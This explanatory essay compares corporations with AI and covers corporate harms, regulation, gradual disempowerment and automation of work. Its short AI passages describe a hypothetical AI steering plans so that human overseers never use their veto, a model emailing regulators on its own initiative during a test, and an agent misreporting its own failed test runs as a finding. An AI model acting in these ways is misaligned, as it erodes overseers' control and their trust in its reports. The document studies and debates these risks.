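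### Whether companies harm people on balance

In a 2023 *Lancet* series on how commerce affects health, Anna Gilmore and colleagues estimated that four industries (tobacco, alcohol, unhealthy food and fossil fuels) account for at least a third of all deaths worldwide. In a 2024 report, the World Health Organization's European office put the number of deaths at about 19 million a year.

Such estimates compare actual deaths with the deaths expected if people did not face a given risk. Suppose that a proportion *p* of people smoke and that smokers die of a certain disease at *r* times the rate of everyone else. The share of deaths from that disease due to smoking is then *p*(*r* − 1) / (1 + *p*(*r* − 1)). If a quarter of people smoke and smoking doubles the risk, the share is 0.25 / 1.25, or 20%. Researchers repeat the calculation for each disease, age group and country, and add up the results.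 They must also avoid counting the same death twice, since a person may smoke, eat badly and breathe dirty air.

The method links deaths to products, which limits what it can show about companies. Alcohol killed people long before corporations existed. The Chinese state owns the world's largest cigarette maker, China National Tobacco Corporation, so the deaths of that company's customers are poor evidence that private companies have escaped public control. The total also counts only harms, not benefits such as the heat for homes and power for hospitals that fossil fuels provide. Whether people gain overall from companies with poorly aligned goals is a separate dispute. The deaths do show that companies can do enormous harm while people remain formally in charge of them.

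Tobacco is the clearest case, because lawsuits have forced the companies to release millions of internal documents. In 1950 researchers in Britain and the United States published large studies that linked smoking to lung cancer. In January 1954 the leading American companies responded with "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers", an advertisement in more than 400 newspapers in which they denied that the link was proven and promised to support research. A 1969 internal memo at Brown & Williamson described doubt as the company's product. In 2006 a federal judge ruled that the companies had deceived the public for decades about the dangers of smoking.

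This resembles what people fear from a misaligned AI system. The companies pursued a known goal at their customers' expense and misled them in order to continue. But the lack of a controlling owner does not explain such conduct. Purdue Pharma, whose OxyContin helped start the American opioid epidemic, belonged to the Sackler family, several of whom sat on its board.

### How long it took to regain control

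Companies have not escaped human control completely. Governments have several times stopped companies that wanted to continue, although it usually took decades.

| Case | Early warning or challenge | Later control | Years between |
|---|---|---|---|
| CFCs in rich countries | 1974: chemists warn of damage to the ozone layer | 1996: production almost entirely ends | 22 |
| AT&T's telephone monopoly | 1949: the US government sues | 1984: the company breaks up | 35 |
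| Cigarettes in the United States | 1950: large studies link smoking to lung cancer | 2009: a federal agency gains authority over tobacco | 59 |
| Leaded petrol in the United States | 1924: workers die of lead poisoning | 1996: a ban covers road vehicles | 72 |

The United States imposed controls on tobacco gradually. Cigarette packets have carried warnings since 1966, and Congress banned broadcast advertising of cigarettes from 1971. In 1998 the four largest tobacco companies agreed to pay 46 states at least $206 billion over 25 years. The share of American adults who smoke fell from about 42% in 1965 to about 11% in 2023. Theodore Holford and colleagues (2014) estimated that smoking killed 17.7 million Americans between 1964 and 2012, and that tobacco control prevented another 8 million early deaths. By that estimate, tobacco control prevented just under a third of the early deaths that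 smoking would have caused.

The response to CFCs, the gases once common in refrigerators and spray cans, was much faster. Their makers disputed the science at first. In 1985 British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica, and two years later governments signed the Montreal Protocol, a treaty to phase the gases out. Only a few companies made CFCs, and the largest, DuPont, could expect to sell the substitutes.

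Leaded petrol went on sale in 1923, and workers who made the additive died the following year. The United States began phasing it out only in the 1970s, and Algeria, the last country to sell it for cars, stopped in 2021. By the 1970s carmakers had their own reason to want unleaded fuel, because lead ruined the catalytic converters they were fitting to meet new pollution rules. The break-up of AT&T had corporate supporters too. The government's first lawsuit ended in 1956 with a settlement that left the company intact. By the time the government sued again in 1974, a smaller company, MCI, was fighting to enter the long-distance market.

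In these cases the public had help from companies that stood to gain, or at least to lose little. The lack of such help may be one reason tobacco was so hard to control, since no cigarette maker could sell a harmless product that smokers wanted as much. This also suggests that people could control AI-run companies by playing them off against one another only if the companies' interests continued to differ.

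A list of successes is a biased sample. Governments agreed in 1992 to limit dangerous climate change, but yearly carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels are now more than 60% higher than in 1990. Antitrust law has also had weaker results than the end of AT&T's monopoly might suggest. A federal judge ruled in 2024 that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in online search, but in 2025 he declined to make it sell its Chrome browser.

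### What partial escape implies for displacement

People control corporations only partly and slowly, and they have failed to prevent some very large harms. But the claim that they have no control does not fit the record, or even the accounts of those who come closest to making it. Stross says corporations avoid pain in the form of lawsuits, prosecution and a falling share price, all of which people cause. Lent wants governments to grant charters only to companies that also pursue social and environmental goals, which he could hardly hope for if companies already controlled every government.

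Corporations' partial escape from human control can count as evidence for displacement by AI. If agents made up of so many people sometimes escape control, agents with no people in them should do so more often. Companies are slowed by meetings, act through people, and have managers who can go to prison. Even so, it took between 22 and 72 years to control the four in the table. An AI-run company would act faster and would have few or no employees who might refuse an order or leak a document. Kuipers imagines an extreme case, perhaps in finance, of a company with no human workers or shareholders.

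The same facts can also count against the prediction that AI will displace humans. Companies have been partly out of human control for centuries without escaping it completely. When they gained at the public's expense, the gains went largely to other people, such as shareholders and executives. On this reading, societies can tolerate a good deal of misbehaviour from powerful agents, so an AI agent that occasionally evades its overseers or successfully lobbies against a rule would not by itself show that humans were about to be displaced.

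The record also offers much less support for predicting absolute displacement than relative displacement. When business groups outweigh average citizens in politics, those citizens lose some influence. This is mild relative displacement if the company itself counts as the winner, but only inequality if its owners do. Companies have ruined particular towns and killed many of their customers, but humanity as a whole has prospered alongside them.

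Which reading is better depends on why corporations have only partly escaped human control. Courts, elections and rival companies have helped restrain them, and in principle could restrain an AI-run company as well. But people inside companies have also restrained them by leaking documents and testifying, and a company without employees would have no one to do this. In 1994 somebody sent thousands of pages of Brown & Williamson's internal documents to a professor in California, and the next year Jeffrey Wigand, the tobacco company's former head of research, testified against it.

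## The case that the precedent holds only while companies are made of people

Leaks like the one at Brown & Williamson depend on a company having people in it. The third camp accepts the precedent only on that condition, for two reasons. A company made of humans cannot think much faster or better than humans do, and because it depends on their work, it has to keep them willing to work for it.

The reasons often appear together, but they imply different warning signs. If limited ability has kept companies in check, AI agents become dangerous only once they are far more capable than people. Agents that merely match people and cost less could be dangerous if companies have been held back by their dependence on people.

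### What a company cannot do

Arbital's *Corporations vs. superintelligences*, by Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers to warn of human extinction from AI, compares the two ability by ability. Companies far exceed individuals at work that many people can do in parallel. No lone engineer could design an airliner as good as Boeing's. When the work can't be divided, a company does about as well as its best employee. If Microsoft had set out to win at Go in 2010, it could have picked the strongest player on its staff, who would still have lost to the world champion. A real test came in 1999, when Garry Kasparov won a single game of chess against more than 50,000 people who voted on their moves over the internet.

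Yudkowsky thinks corporate strategy is more like Go than aircraft design. Outsiders can often see a better plan than the one a company is following, and companies often seem less shrewd than their own chief executives. Companies also do little to improve how they make decisions. Arbital's example is internal prediction markets, in which employees bet on questions such as whether a product will ship on time. Very few companies run them, perhaps because the results embarrass overconfident managers. No company can redesign its employees' brains, whereas an AI system might improve its own algorithms, run faster, or copy itself.

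Some of the limits on companies come from what their employees want. An executive who had a rival murdered would risk prison, while much of the benefit would go to shareholders. Yudkowsky, whose standard example of a dangerous AI is one that turns everything within reach into paperclips, points out that even a tobacco company's staff might object to being turned into paperclips. Companies also face rivals, governments and a public who think as fast as the companies' staff do.

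Arbital therefore rejects both of the other camps' conclusions. It argues that the claim that superintelligent AI would be no more dangerous than corporations assumes anything with a precedent is harmless. Calling corporations the real danger, it argues, changes the subject unless the speaker has already shown that superintelligent AI is harmless or unlikely. This reasoning is persuasive about the paperclip maker, which by assumption wants to kill everyone and has copies that cooperate perfectly. It is less persuasive about the agents that a freight company might use to negotiate contracts. Those agents could be fast and easy to copy without wanting to kill anyone, and they would deal with other companies' agents running at the same speed.

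### A thousand people and one good idea

Robert Miles, who makes videos explaining AI safety, has a simple model of how much better a group can think than its members. In the model, *n* people at a company each suggest one idea independently, and the company keeps the best. The quality of ideas is normally distributed with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 20, so about two-thirds score between 80 and 120.

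The best of *n* ideas scores below *x* only if all of them do. If each idea has probability *F*(*x*) of scoring below *x*, the best does so with probability *F*(*x*)ⁿ. The average score of the best idea is 100 + 20*m*, where *m* is the average maximum of *n* draws from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The value of *m* is 0.56 for two people, 2.51 for a hundred and 3.24 for a thousand.

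| People asked | Average best idea in the model | Figure Miles gives |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 111 | 107 |
| 100 | 150 | about 125 |
| 1,000 | 165 | about 135 |
| 7 billion | 228 | none |

The figures from Miles's simulation are too low for the standard deviation he states, and fit one between 10 and 12. His conclusion still holds, because returns diminish sharply in the corrected figures too. The first hundred people raise the score by 50 points, and the next nine hundred add 15. Asking everyone on Earth instead of a thousand people adds 63 points, but takes seven million times as many people.

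Miles thinks even this is too generous to companies. Colleagues tend to have similar ideas because they share training and information. If the correlation between any two people's ideas were 0.5, the best of a thousand would average about 146 instead of 165. Managers must also recognise the best idea. If their judgments had random errors as large as the spread of the ideas, that alone would also lower the average to about 146. Together, the two problems would lower it to about 126, which is about what a perfect judge could expect from six or seven independent people.

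The second problem is that a company can use only the ideas its people recognize as good, and no amount of hiring removes that limit. In 2016 AlphaGo, a program built by Google DeepMind, played a move against the Go champion Lee Sedol that a commentator took for a mistake but that turned out to be close to decisive. A company playing Go by committee would have rejected the move even if a junior employee had suggested it. Judging an idea is often easier than having it, as Miles accepts, but predicting whether a rocket will explode without an expensive test can require knowing nearly as much as its designer.

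The model also suggests that raising the average quality of an AI system's ideas would help much more than adding copies of it. A thousand copies might add little, because they are likely to have similar ideas. A single system whose ideas averaged 170 would usually beat the thousand people by itself. If its owner insisted on approving each idea, the human ceiling would still apply, so a company would gain most by letting the system act without approval.

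### Slow enough to govern

Engineers distinguish throughput, the amount of work a system completes in a given time, from latency, the time it takes to complete one piece. An insurer might settle ten thousand claims a day while each claimant waits three weeks. Hiring more clerks lets the insurer settle more claims, but does not shorten the wait much if the medical report, the valuation and the signature must be done in order.

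A company can get far more done in a given time than any individual, but it can't react faster than the people whose decisions it waits for, and it usually reacts much more slowly. Miles thinks this slowness is a large part of why people can control companies, since even governments can sometimes keep up with them. Suppose a regulator needs six months to investigate and forbid a practice. A company whose board meets monthly could change course six times in that period, while an AI-run company that reconsidered its strategy every hour could do so more than 4,000 times.

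Some companies already act this fast in parts of their business. On 1 August 2012, faulty software at the American trading firm Knight Capital sent millions of unintended orders to the stock market. The firm lost more than $440 million in about 45 minutes, before its staff could stop the software. They had a strong reason to act quickly, because most of the loss fell on Knight itself. The regulator fined the firm more than a year later.

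### How much ability would be too much

In their reply to Grace, Jenner and Treutlein say they worry less about corporations than about AI because companies have no clear way of becoming more powerful than humanity. A company contains only a small part of humanity. Walmart, the largest private employer, has about 2.1 million staff, roughly one in 4,000 people worldwide. A company's members also want different things and lose a lot by coordinating badly. Jenner and Treutlein do think economic competition could lead to very bad outcomes in the long run, but if it does, they expect that to happen far more slowly than AI is improving.

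Grace had said that the usual argument about AI has an absurd consequence, which is that corporations would be dangerous too. Nate Soares, who works with Yudkowsky at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, replied in one line on Twitter that people cannot "stack into superintelligent corps", but that if they could, somebody would need to give those companies good values. Soares accepts the consequence and denies only that real companies are capable enough for the argument to apply.

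That answer is consistent, and it gives the difference between corporations and AI that Grace asked for. A company that tried to seize power rather than trade would have a tiny chance of success because it is made of people, and nothing similar would keep an AI system's chance tiny forever. But nobody knows how far above human ability an AI system would have to be before the danger began.

Limited ability may not be the whole explanation, though. Power has seldom depended on an idea that nobody else could have had. Raising money, building factories and lobbying are all easy to divide among many people, so by Arbital's own account companies should already be superhuman at them. Companies have still not displaced people, which suggests that something else has also held them back.

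### Companies that run on people

Kulveit and colleagues think the missing factor is dependence. They apply it to economies, states and culture as well as to companies, in six claims:

1. These systems mostly produce outcomes that people want, but nothing about them guarantees it.
2. People keep them that way by explicit control, such as voting and choosing what to buy, and by implicit alignment, which comes from the systems' reliance on human work and thought.
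3. If the systems come to rely less on people, both kinds of influence weaken, and outcomes may drift away from what people want.
4. Where a system already rewards harmful behaviour, AI may pursue those rewards more effectively than people do.
5. Trouble in one system spreads to the others. A company can turn money into political influence, for example, and political influence back into money.
6. If the systems drift together, people could lose the ability to command resources or influence events, and eventually even to keep themselves alive.

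*Position* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025), a version of the paper for a machine-learning conference, puts the last claim in its subtitle, that humanity faces "existential risk from gradual disempowerment".

The argument depends mostly on the second claim, which is hard to check because nobody has ever seen a large company or state without people in it. Imagine a housing company that orders its staff to evict every tenant who is a month behind with the rent. One clerk loses the file of a woman who has just come out of hospital. Another gives a family until after Christmas, and two others resign. Tenants then experience a milder policy than the one the company ordered, though the company never decided to be merciful. Political scientists call public employees with this kind of discretion street-level bureaucrats. Software that handled the files would carry out the order as written.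 To replace the clerks, it would only need to do the paperwork about as well as they do, at a lower price.

Explicit control relies partly on the same people. An inspector learns about a dangerous factory from someone who works there, and voters can press a government harder when it needs their taxes and military service.

Conscience is the less reliable part of implicit alignment. Most people who worked for tobacco companies did their jobs, and so did most of Purdue Pharma's sales staff. A company's need for staff who are alive, reasonably healthy and willing to work is more reliable, because it applies even when nobody inside has any scruples. Unlike the ability argument, this need also explains why companies that were already very good at making money had to spend so much of it on wages.

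### Whether companies were ever aligned

Critics have questioned the first claim, that these systems have served people reasonably well. In one exchange about the paper, a reader argued that people have benefited from companies and states even though both were poorly aligned with human interests. The reader compared this to maximising national income. Raising it makes nearly everyone better off at first, but a government that keeps maximising it and ignores how it is shared can produce an outcome a democracy would not have chosen. On this account AI continues an old trend, and only removing the last humans from decisions is new. The reader thought that step would be much closer to the traditional picture of people losing control of AI than to a new kind of danger.

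The reader also listed what had restrained companies so far: they can do only what they can persuade people to do, their directors are human, and their employees can report crimes. One of the paper's six writers replied, with some exasperation, that this was what the paper said. A bureaucracy made up of humans can take only actions that humans can think of and are willing to carry out.

The two agreed about the mechanism but disagreed about how to describe the past. Their disagreement matters mainly to anyone using the precedent as a forecast, and neither description makes that forecast reassuring. If companies have served people well because people staffed them, that record gives little comfort about companies without staff. If companies have served people badly even with people inside, removing those people looks worse still.

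The reply also combines the two versions of this camp's argument. "Actions that human minds can think of" is a limit on ability, and "actions that humans are willing to carry out" is a dependence on people. AI could remove the limit and the dependence at different times. A company might let a system that no human could match set its strategy while still needing thousands of people to unload lorries.

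### Whether obedient agents would be enough

Kulveit and colleagues claim that aligning each AI system with its designers' intentions would not be enough, and this claim has drawn more criticism than anything else in their paper. A commenter on their forum post doubts that the failure they describe is plausible if people can align individual systems at little extra cost. Another commenter supports this objection with the optimistic case. An owner with a faithful AI adviser can ask what will happen. If the adviser expects people to lose control of the economy, the owner can ask how to prevent it, and the answer might include forms of cooperation that nobody has tried. On this view, if people end up powerless against their will, their AI systems must have failed them.

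The same commenter then gives the pessimistic case, without choosing between it and the optimistic one. People often want incompatible things. Someone may want to be safe in twenty years and also want to avoid causing trouble today, and a system that respects the second wish is obeying its owner even if the owner later regrets it. An AI system that does what people want will not necessarily make them want wiser things.

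Good advice also doesn't change each company's incentives. The two freight companies from earlier could both learn from honest AI systems that people will eventually lose their influence if companies drop human approval. Each would still lose customers if it alone kept the approval step. They would need an agreement that both could enforce, and they would have to settle what each would give up. AI might help them reach one, but each company would still want the better terms. On a larger scale, Kulveit and colleagues similarly suggest developing AI delegates that would represent people's interests faithfully and be quick enough to keep up with other AI systems.

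The AI safety researcher Fabien Roger raises a different objection, that most people could lose power but other people would gain it. He asks how shareholders would lose their purchasing power. If AI agents run the companies and shareholders own them, the natural result is very rich shareholders, who could fund art or fill the world with happy lizards if they liked. He also asks why no politician would win an election by pointing out that everyone is starving while the economy builds gold statues to AI gods. Roger wants a concrete story in which every step is plausible and no human ends up in charge. His request is reasonable, and the reply he received was fairly general. One of the paper's writers could imagine serious disempowerment without any of Roger's assumptions failing completely, and expected the assumption about AI rights to fail first.

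Tom Davidson shares this doubt in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*. He considers it coherent that all humans could lose power even with alignment solved, but guesses that this is ten times less likely than either an extreme concentration of power in a few people or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. He adds that people are selfish, closed-minded and often incompetent, so handing decisions to well-aligned AI could turn out very well. Even if his guess is right, a family with no shares could lose as much influence to a few owners as it would to machines.

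Kulveit replies to Davidson that the people nominally in charge of a large organisation often serve it more than they direct it. His example is the British tax office, His Majesty's Revenue and Customs. Officials have collected customs in the monarch's name since about the thirteenth century. Kings once had considerable influence over these taxes and could spend the money, but the present king has neither power. AI systems aligned with a government or a company might likewise leave its human leaders with only titles and signatures.

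Another participant objected that kings did not lose power gradually and peacefully. Charles I tried to rule against Parliament and was executed in 1649, and James II was deposed in 1688. Later monarchs gave up their remaining power partly because they knew what had happened to those who refused. This history is correct, and it makes the example less useful as a model of quiet displacement. But Kulveit is right that an office can keep its name, ceremonies and income for centuries after its holder has stopped making the decisions.

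*The Veto Variable* (2026) argues that people could reach a similar state without any competition among companies. It considers one AI agent that correctly understands human welfare and tries to increase it. For this agent, the possibility that people will overrule a good plan is an obstacle. Suppose a hospital system schedules operations in patients' best interests, and a committee sometimes delays its plans by mistake. The system could save lives by presenting each plan in the way least likely to provoke a veto. Eventually the committee would still have its veto but never use it. This suggests that serving people's welfare and leaving them in charge are separate goals, and that an AI system might achieve one while undermining the other.

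*Who's in Charge?* (2026) offers some evidence about how individuals hand over judgement to AI. It studied 1.5 million conversations with the chatbot Claude, looking for cases where relying on it might distort people's beliefs or values or lead them to act against those values. Severe cases made up fewer than one in a thousand conversations, though they were more common when people asked about personal matters such as relationships. The study connects this to the paper by Kulveit and colleagues: if teams of people and AI produce work that reflects human values less well than people would alone, but win because they are faster or better, then more and more important work will drift from those values. The rate is low, and chatbot users are not companies, but the study shows that people sometimes choose to hand over judgement when no employer or market forces them to.

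*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* takes the middle position that aligning AI systems deals with only part of the problem, because the outcome also depends on who gives the systems authority and what they gain by it. That seems right, though incomplete. Reliable alignment would make displacement less likely because people could at least trust the warnings they received, though they might still be unable to act on them.

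### Opposition on the way

In an August 2026 critique, Jedlička argues that gradual scenarios assume AI progress continues unhindered. He directs this criticism most directly at a model by Ishizaki and Sugiyama (2025), in which AI systems improve themselves until they leave human control. The model explicitly assumes no outside disruption apart from limited resources. His criticism of Kulveit and colleagues is narrower and concerns the one-sided feedback mentioned earlier.

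Jedlička supports his critique with the history of technology, borrowing the historian Alex Roland's image of an invention as an open door that people can decide whether to walk through. Their choice depends on what they believe is coming. A rumour that a bank is about to fail can make it fail, because frightened customers withdraw their money. In the same way, the expectation of very powerful AI could set off protests, new political coalitions or conflict between states well before the technology arrives. Jedlička calls such a disruption a social singularity and thinks it could redirect or reverse the development of AI.

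For companies, then, people might rebel against losing their jobs and influence while employers still needed many of them. But they might also wait until agents had taken over most of the work, especially if the early stages made them richer. Jedlička gives good reasons to expect opposition, but no particular reason to expect it while employers still need many workers.

Some people would not want to resist at all. Matthew Barnett asks whether a peaceful loss of human power might be a good thing, in a reply to another copy of the post by Kulveit and colleagues. Industrialisation reduced the influence of the European aristocracy, and few people now regard that as a disaster. He compares humanity's future position to that of retired people, who live off savings, investments and government payments without working. In the terms used here, Barnett is arguing that relative displacement need not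 become absolute.

But the aristocrats had an advantage that humans might lack. The factory owners and workers who overtook them were also human, so the new economy still had to produce bread, houses and medicine, which a duke could buy like anyone else. An economy of AI-run companies might need electricity and computer chips far more than wheat. *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, a sympathetic review of the paper, accepts that a future outside human control could still go well for people, but considers this very hard to arrange, especially if humans lose control by accident.

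### When the company itself uses AI

Before comparing corporations with AI, Miles assumes for simplicity that companies do not use AI themselves. Without this assumption, he says, the problem becomes recursive. Companies now use AI for a great deal of their work, so the assumption no longer holds, and corporations are becoming more like AI systems.

The limits in this section may therefore disappear one task at a time within existing companies. A haulage company could let AI agents change its prices and routes every few minutes while people still drove its lorries. Regulators would struggle to keep up, but the drivers could halt the company by striking. A warehouse company might instead replace all its packers with robots and leave every important decision to a board that met once a month. Regulators could easily keep up with that company, but it would have no packers left to strike.

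## Whether companies will still need human workers

Work gives people two kinds of influence over companies. An employer that needs workers has to pay them, and they can bargain over how much. Because they work inside the company, they can also refuse orders, leak documents or strike.

### Bargaining and refusing

The Ford Motor Company discovered its workers' bargaining power after it introduced the moving assembly line in 1913. Many of them hated the new work and quit, so Ford had to hire more than 50,000 people that year to keep about 14,000 jobs filled. In January 1914 it roughly doubled basic pay to five dollars a day and shortened the working day from nine hours to eight. Far fewer workers quit after that. Historians still argue about Ford's motives, and the company sent inspectors to workers' homes to check that they lived soberly enough to qualify for the raise. But the company is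 unlikely to have offered so much if it could have managed without these workers.

In 2018, Google's staff used their position inside the company to protest when they learned that it was helping the American military analyse drone footage with AI. Thousands signed a letter, about a dozen resigned, and in June Google said it would not renew the contract. Other companies were willing to do the work, so the protest changed Google's conduct more than the military's.

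Refusing is easier for people with bargaining power. AI engineers were scarce in 2018 and could quickly find other jobs. In 2024, after large layoffs across the industry, Google fired about 50 people over protests against a contract with the Israeli government, and it kept the contract. The cases also differ in other ways, such as that some of the 2024 protesters had occupied offices. Leaking takes less bargaining power because one employee with access to the files may be enough.

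AI agents might also refuse bad orders. In a test Anthropic described in 2025, its model Claude Opus 4, instructed to act boldly, emailed American regulators about what looked like faked clinical trial data. However, an agent's refusals depend on how its developer trained it, and a company that disliked them could buy a different model. A thousand copies of one model might also all comply with a bad order that a few in a thousand clerks would probably object to.

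### The share of income that goes to work

The labour share, the part of national income paid to people for work, is a rough measure of how much an economy depends on human workers. According to Kulveit and colleagues, it has stayed at around 60% in the United States for over a century. Over that time, tractors, electric motors and computers took over a great deal of the work people did. Farming employed about two in five American workers in 1900 and employs fewer than one in fifty now, but workers as a group kept their share of income because they moved into other jobs.

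More recent figures are less steady. The official measure of the labour share in American businesses outside farming was mostly between 60% and 65% in the second half of the twentieth century, but had fallen below 55% by late 2025. Loukas Karabarbounis and Brent Neiman (2014) found that the labour share of companies around the world had fallen by about five percentage points since the 1970s. Most of the decline happened before AI could do much office work.

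Economists disagree about how much of the fall in labor's share of income is real. If a self-employed plumber takes home $80,000, statisticians have to guess how much of it is wages and how much is profit. Michael Elsby, Bart Hobijn and Ayşegül Şahin (2013) attributed about a third of the American decline to how official figures handle such income. American statisticians also now count spending on research and software as investment, which raises measured profits but not wages. Dongya Koh and colleagues (2020) found that without this change, the decline largely disappears.

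These disputes are over a few percentage points, whereas full substitution could eventually take the labour share close to zero. But the disputes make the labour share a poor early warning. If AI had reduced it by three points, economists could argue for years over whether it had fallen at all.

### What a worker is worth when AI can do the job

The economists Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz distinguish AI from earlier machines that took over particular tasks. A calculator did the arithmetic, but a person still had to decide what to calculate. AI might do both, which Korinek and Stiglitz call worker-replacing technological change. They argue that this change would make society as a whole richer, so the winners could afford to compensate the losers, but that markets alone would not make them do so.

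Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, works out what would happen to wages if AI could do every kind of paid work. He defines artificial general intelligence as the knowledge of how to turn computing power into any kind of useful work. Even with this knowledge, companies would not automate everything at once, because computing power used for one job is unavailable for another.

Suppose AI needs five units of compute to do an hour of a translator's work, and each unit would add $8 to output if a company used it elsewhere. Replacing the translator for an hour then costs $40. Employers will not go on paying her more than that, but competition between them should keep her hourly wage close to $40, since hiring her frees $40 worth of compute. In general, the hourly wage for a task cannot stay above *A* × *α*, where *α* is the compute AI needs to do an hour of the task and *A* is the value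 of a unit of compute in other uses.

Restrepo distinguishes bottleneck work from supplementary work. Bottleneck work, such as producing energy or moving goods, has to expand for the economy to keep growing, and its price soars if it doesn't. Supplementary work, such as crafts or hospitality, can stay at a fixed amount without holding anything else back. He shows that AI eventually takes part in all bottleneck work, because a fixed number of people could not keep up with a growing economy by themselves.

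If all work is bottleneck work, long-run output is *A* × (*Q* + *H*), where *A* is output per unit of compute, *Q* is the economy's compute and *H* is the compute needed to replace every worker. The labour share is *H* / (*Q* + *H*), which approaches zero as *Q* grows. For example, if human work is worth 60 in an economy of 100 and is still worth 60 when output reaches 10,000, the labour share falls from 60% to 0.6% even though nobody's wage has fallen.

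Restrepo cites estimates that all the world's computers could perform about 10²¹ operations a second in 2023, and that a human brain performs at least 10¹⁶. By those estimates, the computers matched at most 100,000 brains. He also cites an estimate that compute could eventually reach 10⁵⁴ operations a second, which would make the brainpower of eight billion people negligible by comparison. These comparisons are very rough, because AI may need far fewer operations than a brain to do the same work, as a pocket calculator does for arithmetic.

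The same change would weaken strikes. Production today needs both people and machines, so economists usually multiply their contributions. In a standard formula with a labour share of 60%, output falls by about a third if half of all workers stop, and to nothing if they all do. In Restrepo's AGI economy, the contributions are added instead. If half the workers in the example stopped, output would fall from 10,000 to 9,970. Restrepo's title refers to the claim that the economy would collapse today if half of us stopped working, but that with AGI we would not be missed.

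Strikers at a bottleneck in production have often had far more leverage than their pay would suggest. In the winter of 1936–37, a few thousand people in Flint, Michigan, occupied plants that General Motors relied on for car bodies and engines, and nearly halted its production across the country. The company recognised their union after 44 days. Companies have an extra reason to automate such jobs, because this would remove the threat of a strike as well as wage costs.

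### When wages fall

The example with a labour share of 0.6% assumes that people already earn no more than it would cost to replace them. Many earn more because their skills are scarce. If a surgeon earns $300 an hour and AI learns to do everything she does for $90, her wage will drop to about $90. Restrepo finds that such a drop is unavoidable when AI learns a group of workers' last remaining task and companies have enough compute to use it immediately.

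If compute is scarce, the change is gentler because companies first automate the tasks that need the least compute, and workers move to the others. Their wages may slip while they move, but total wages keep rising. If compute is plentiful and companies are only waiting for better algorithms, each breakthrough can suddenly cut some people's pay, while those whose work AI cannot yet do earn large premiums.

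In this model, wages do not fall just because AI becomes more efficient. If AI became twice as efficient at everything, an hour of translation would take half as much compute, but each unit of compute would be worth twice as much elsewhere, and the translator could still earn $40. Her wage would fall if AI improved faster at translation than at other work.

Restrepo argues that workers as a group cannot earn less than they did before AGI. A representative group of them could always set up a zone without AI and produce what they used to. If they earned less in the wider economy than they could produce in the zone, moving there would raise total output, which is impossible if markets are already using everyone efficiently. The argument covers only total wages, so some workers could still lose a great deal.

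Restrepo points out that the argument also assumes compute and human skill are the only scarce resources. People in the zone would need land and electricity, and a tenant farmer would have to leave if a data centre could pay twenty times as much for the field. Restrepo thinks AGI would help to expand supplies of land and energy, and that people would gain as owners of them even if wages fell, but this would be little help to someone who owned neither. Rising rents are therefore the most direct way for falling wages to lead to absolute displacement.

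### Work that might stay human

Restrepo thinks much of today's work might never be automated. Companies might use their compute to master fusion energy or defend the Earth against asteroids, and leave restaurants and concerts much as they are.

People may also prefer a human for some jobs, even if a machine is more skilled. Restrepo doubts that this preference would survive a large enough difference in quality. He imagines an AI therapist that is always available and knows its patient perfectly, and he asks whether parents would keep a sick child from the best medical care because it lacked a human touch. They probably would not, because they want the child to be healthy. But parents go to a school play to see their own children, even though other actors would be better. Work that people value because of who does it could stay human indefinitely, although it employs few people now.

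Even so, it would not guarantee rising pay. If a waiter's wage rose above the cost of the compute needed to replace him, restaurants would have a reason to automate the job. People who lost other work would also compete for his job, which would push his wage down further.

Physical work might take longer to automate than office work. A builder could grow rich if AI made architects, lawyers and accountants cheap while everyone still needed builders. Restrepo's model allows for such premiums, but only until machines can do the building too, which he assumes will eventually happen.

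Another reason for optimism is comparative advantage. A lawyer who types faster than her secretary may still employ him, because she cannot bill for the time she spends typing. AI could likewise be better than people at everything and still leave them some work. Benzell and Fradkin, in *Will Super-Intelligence's Opportunity Costs Save Human Labor?*, compare this to people trading with ants, and suggest that Restrepo's paper formalizes the idea.

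Comparative advantage is a sound idea, but it guarantees only that people's work has some value. If AI could do an hour of someone's work for ten cents' worth of compute, that person could earn up to ten cents for the hour. Comparative advantage also would not reserve whole occupations for people. Restrepo compares the AGI economy to a very large country trading with a very small one. The large country has to produce nearly everything for itself because the small one cannot supply enough, and the large country's costs set the prices at which the small one sells.

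The cost of compute already limits what companies automate. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, a November 2026 comparison of AI models, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues observe that many tasks are not worth the price of Claude Fable 5.2, one of the most capable models. That price protects a worker only if cheaper models cannot do the job either.

### AI agents in charge of a shop

In spring 2025 Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, let the model Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. The shop had a refrigerator, some baskets and a tablet for payments. Claude looked for suppliers, set prices and answered customers' messages, while people from Andon Labs restocked the shelves. It started with about $1,000 and ended with less than $800.

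A competent shopkeeper would not have made most of its mistakes. It sold metal cubes below cost, let staff talk it into discounts, and for a while told customers to pay into an account that did not exist. It also passed up an offer of $100 for a pack of soft drinks that cost about $15.

Later in 2025 the companies tried newer models with better tools for tracking costs, and made a second agent chief executive. The business then mostly stopped losing money. But a similar machine in the *Wall Street Journal*'s newsroom lost hundreds of dollars, as journalists talked it into giving away much of its stock, including a games console.

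These trials are weak evidence about what AI could do now, because the models they used are more than a year old. In November 2026 Ethan Mollick, a professor who writes about AI, included starting a profitable business in his tests of Claude Fable 5.2, and he called the model "almost" AGI, according to Mowshowitz (2026), *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*. The division of work in the office shop may be more informative than its losses. An agent made the decisions and people carried the boxes, so in some companies AI may replace managers before it replaces the people they manage.

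### Tests on real office work

The research group Epoch AI has tested whether AI could replace its staff. In October 2026, it gave six models 11 tasks from its daily work, such as designing graphics and drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Epoch marked the results against the standards it sets for employees. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch could safely hand the task over to the model.

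The two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 65% on average, but Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) warn in *We tried to automate Epoch* that this does not mean AI is 65% of the way to replacing their colleagues. Epoch would have rejected or revised every piece of the models' work if a person had submitted it, and somebody still has to find the mistakes. In one experiment, GPT-6 Astra set a limit so low that 22% of its test runs could not produce an answer, then reported those failures as an important finding about the models it was testing.

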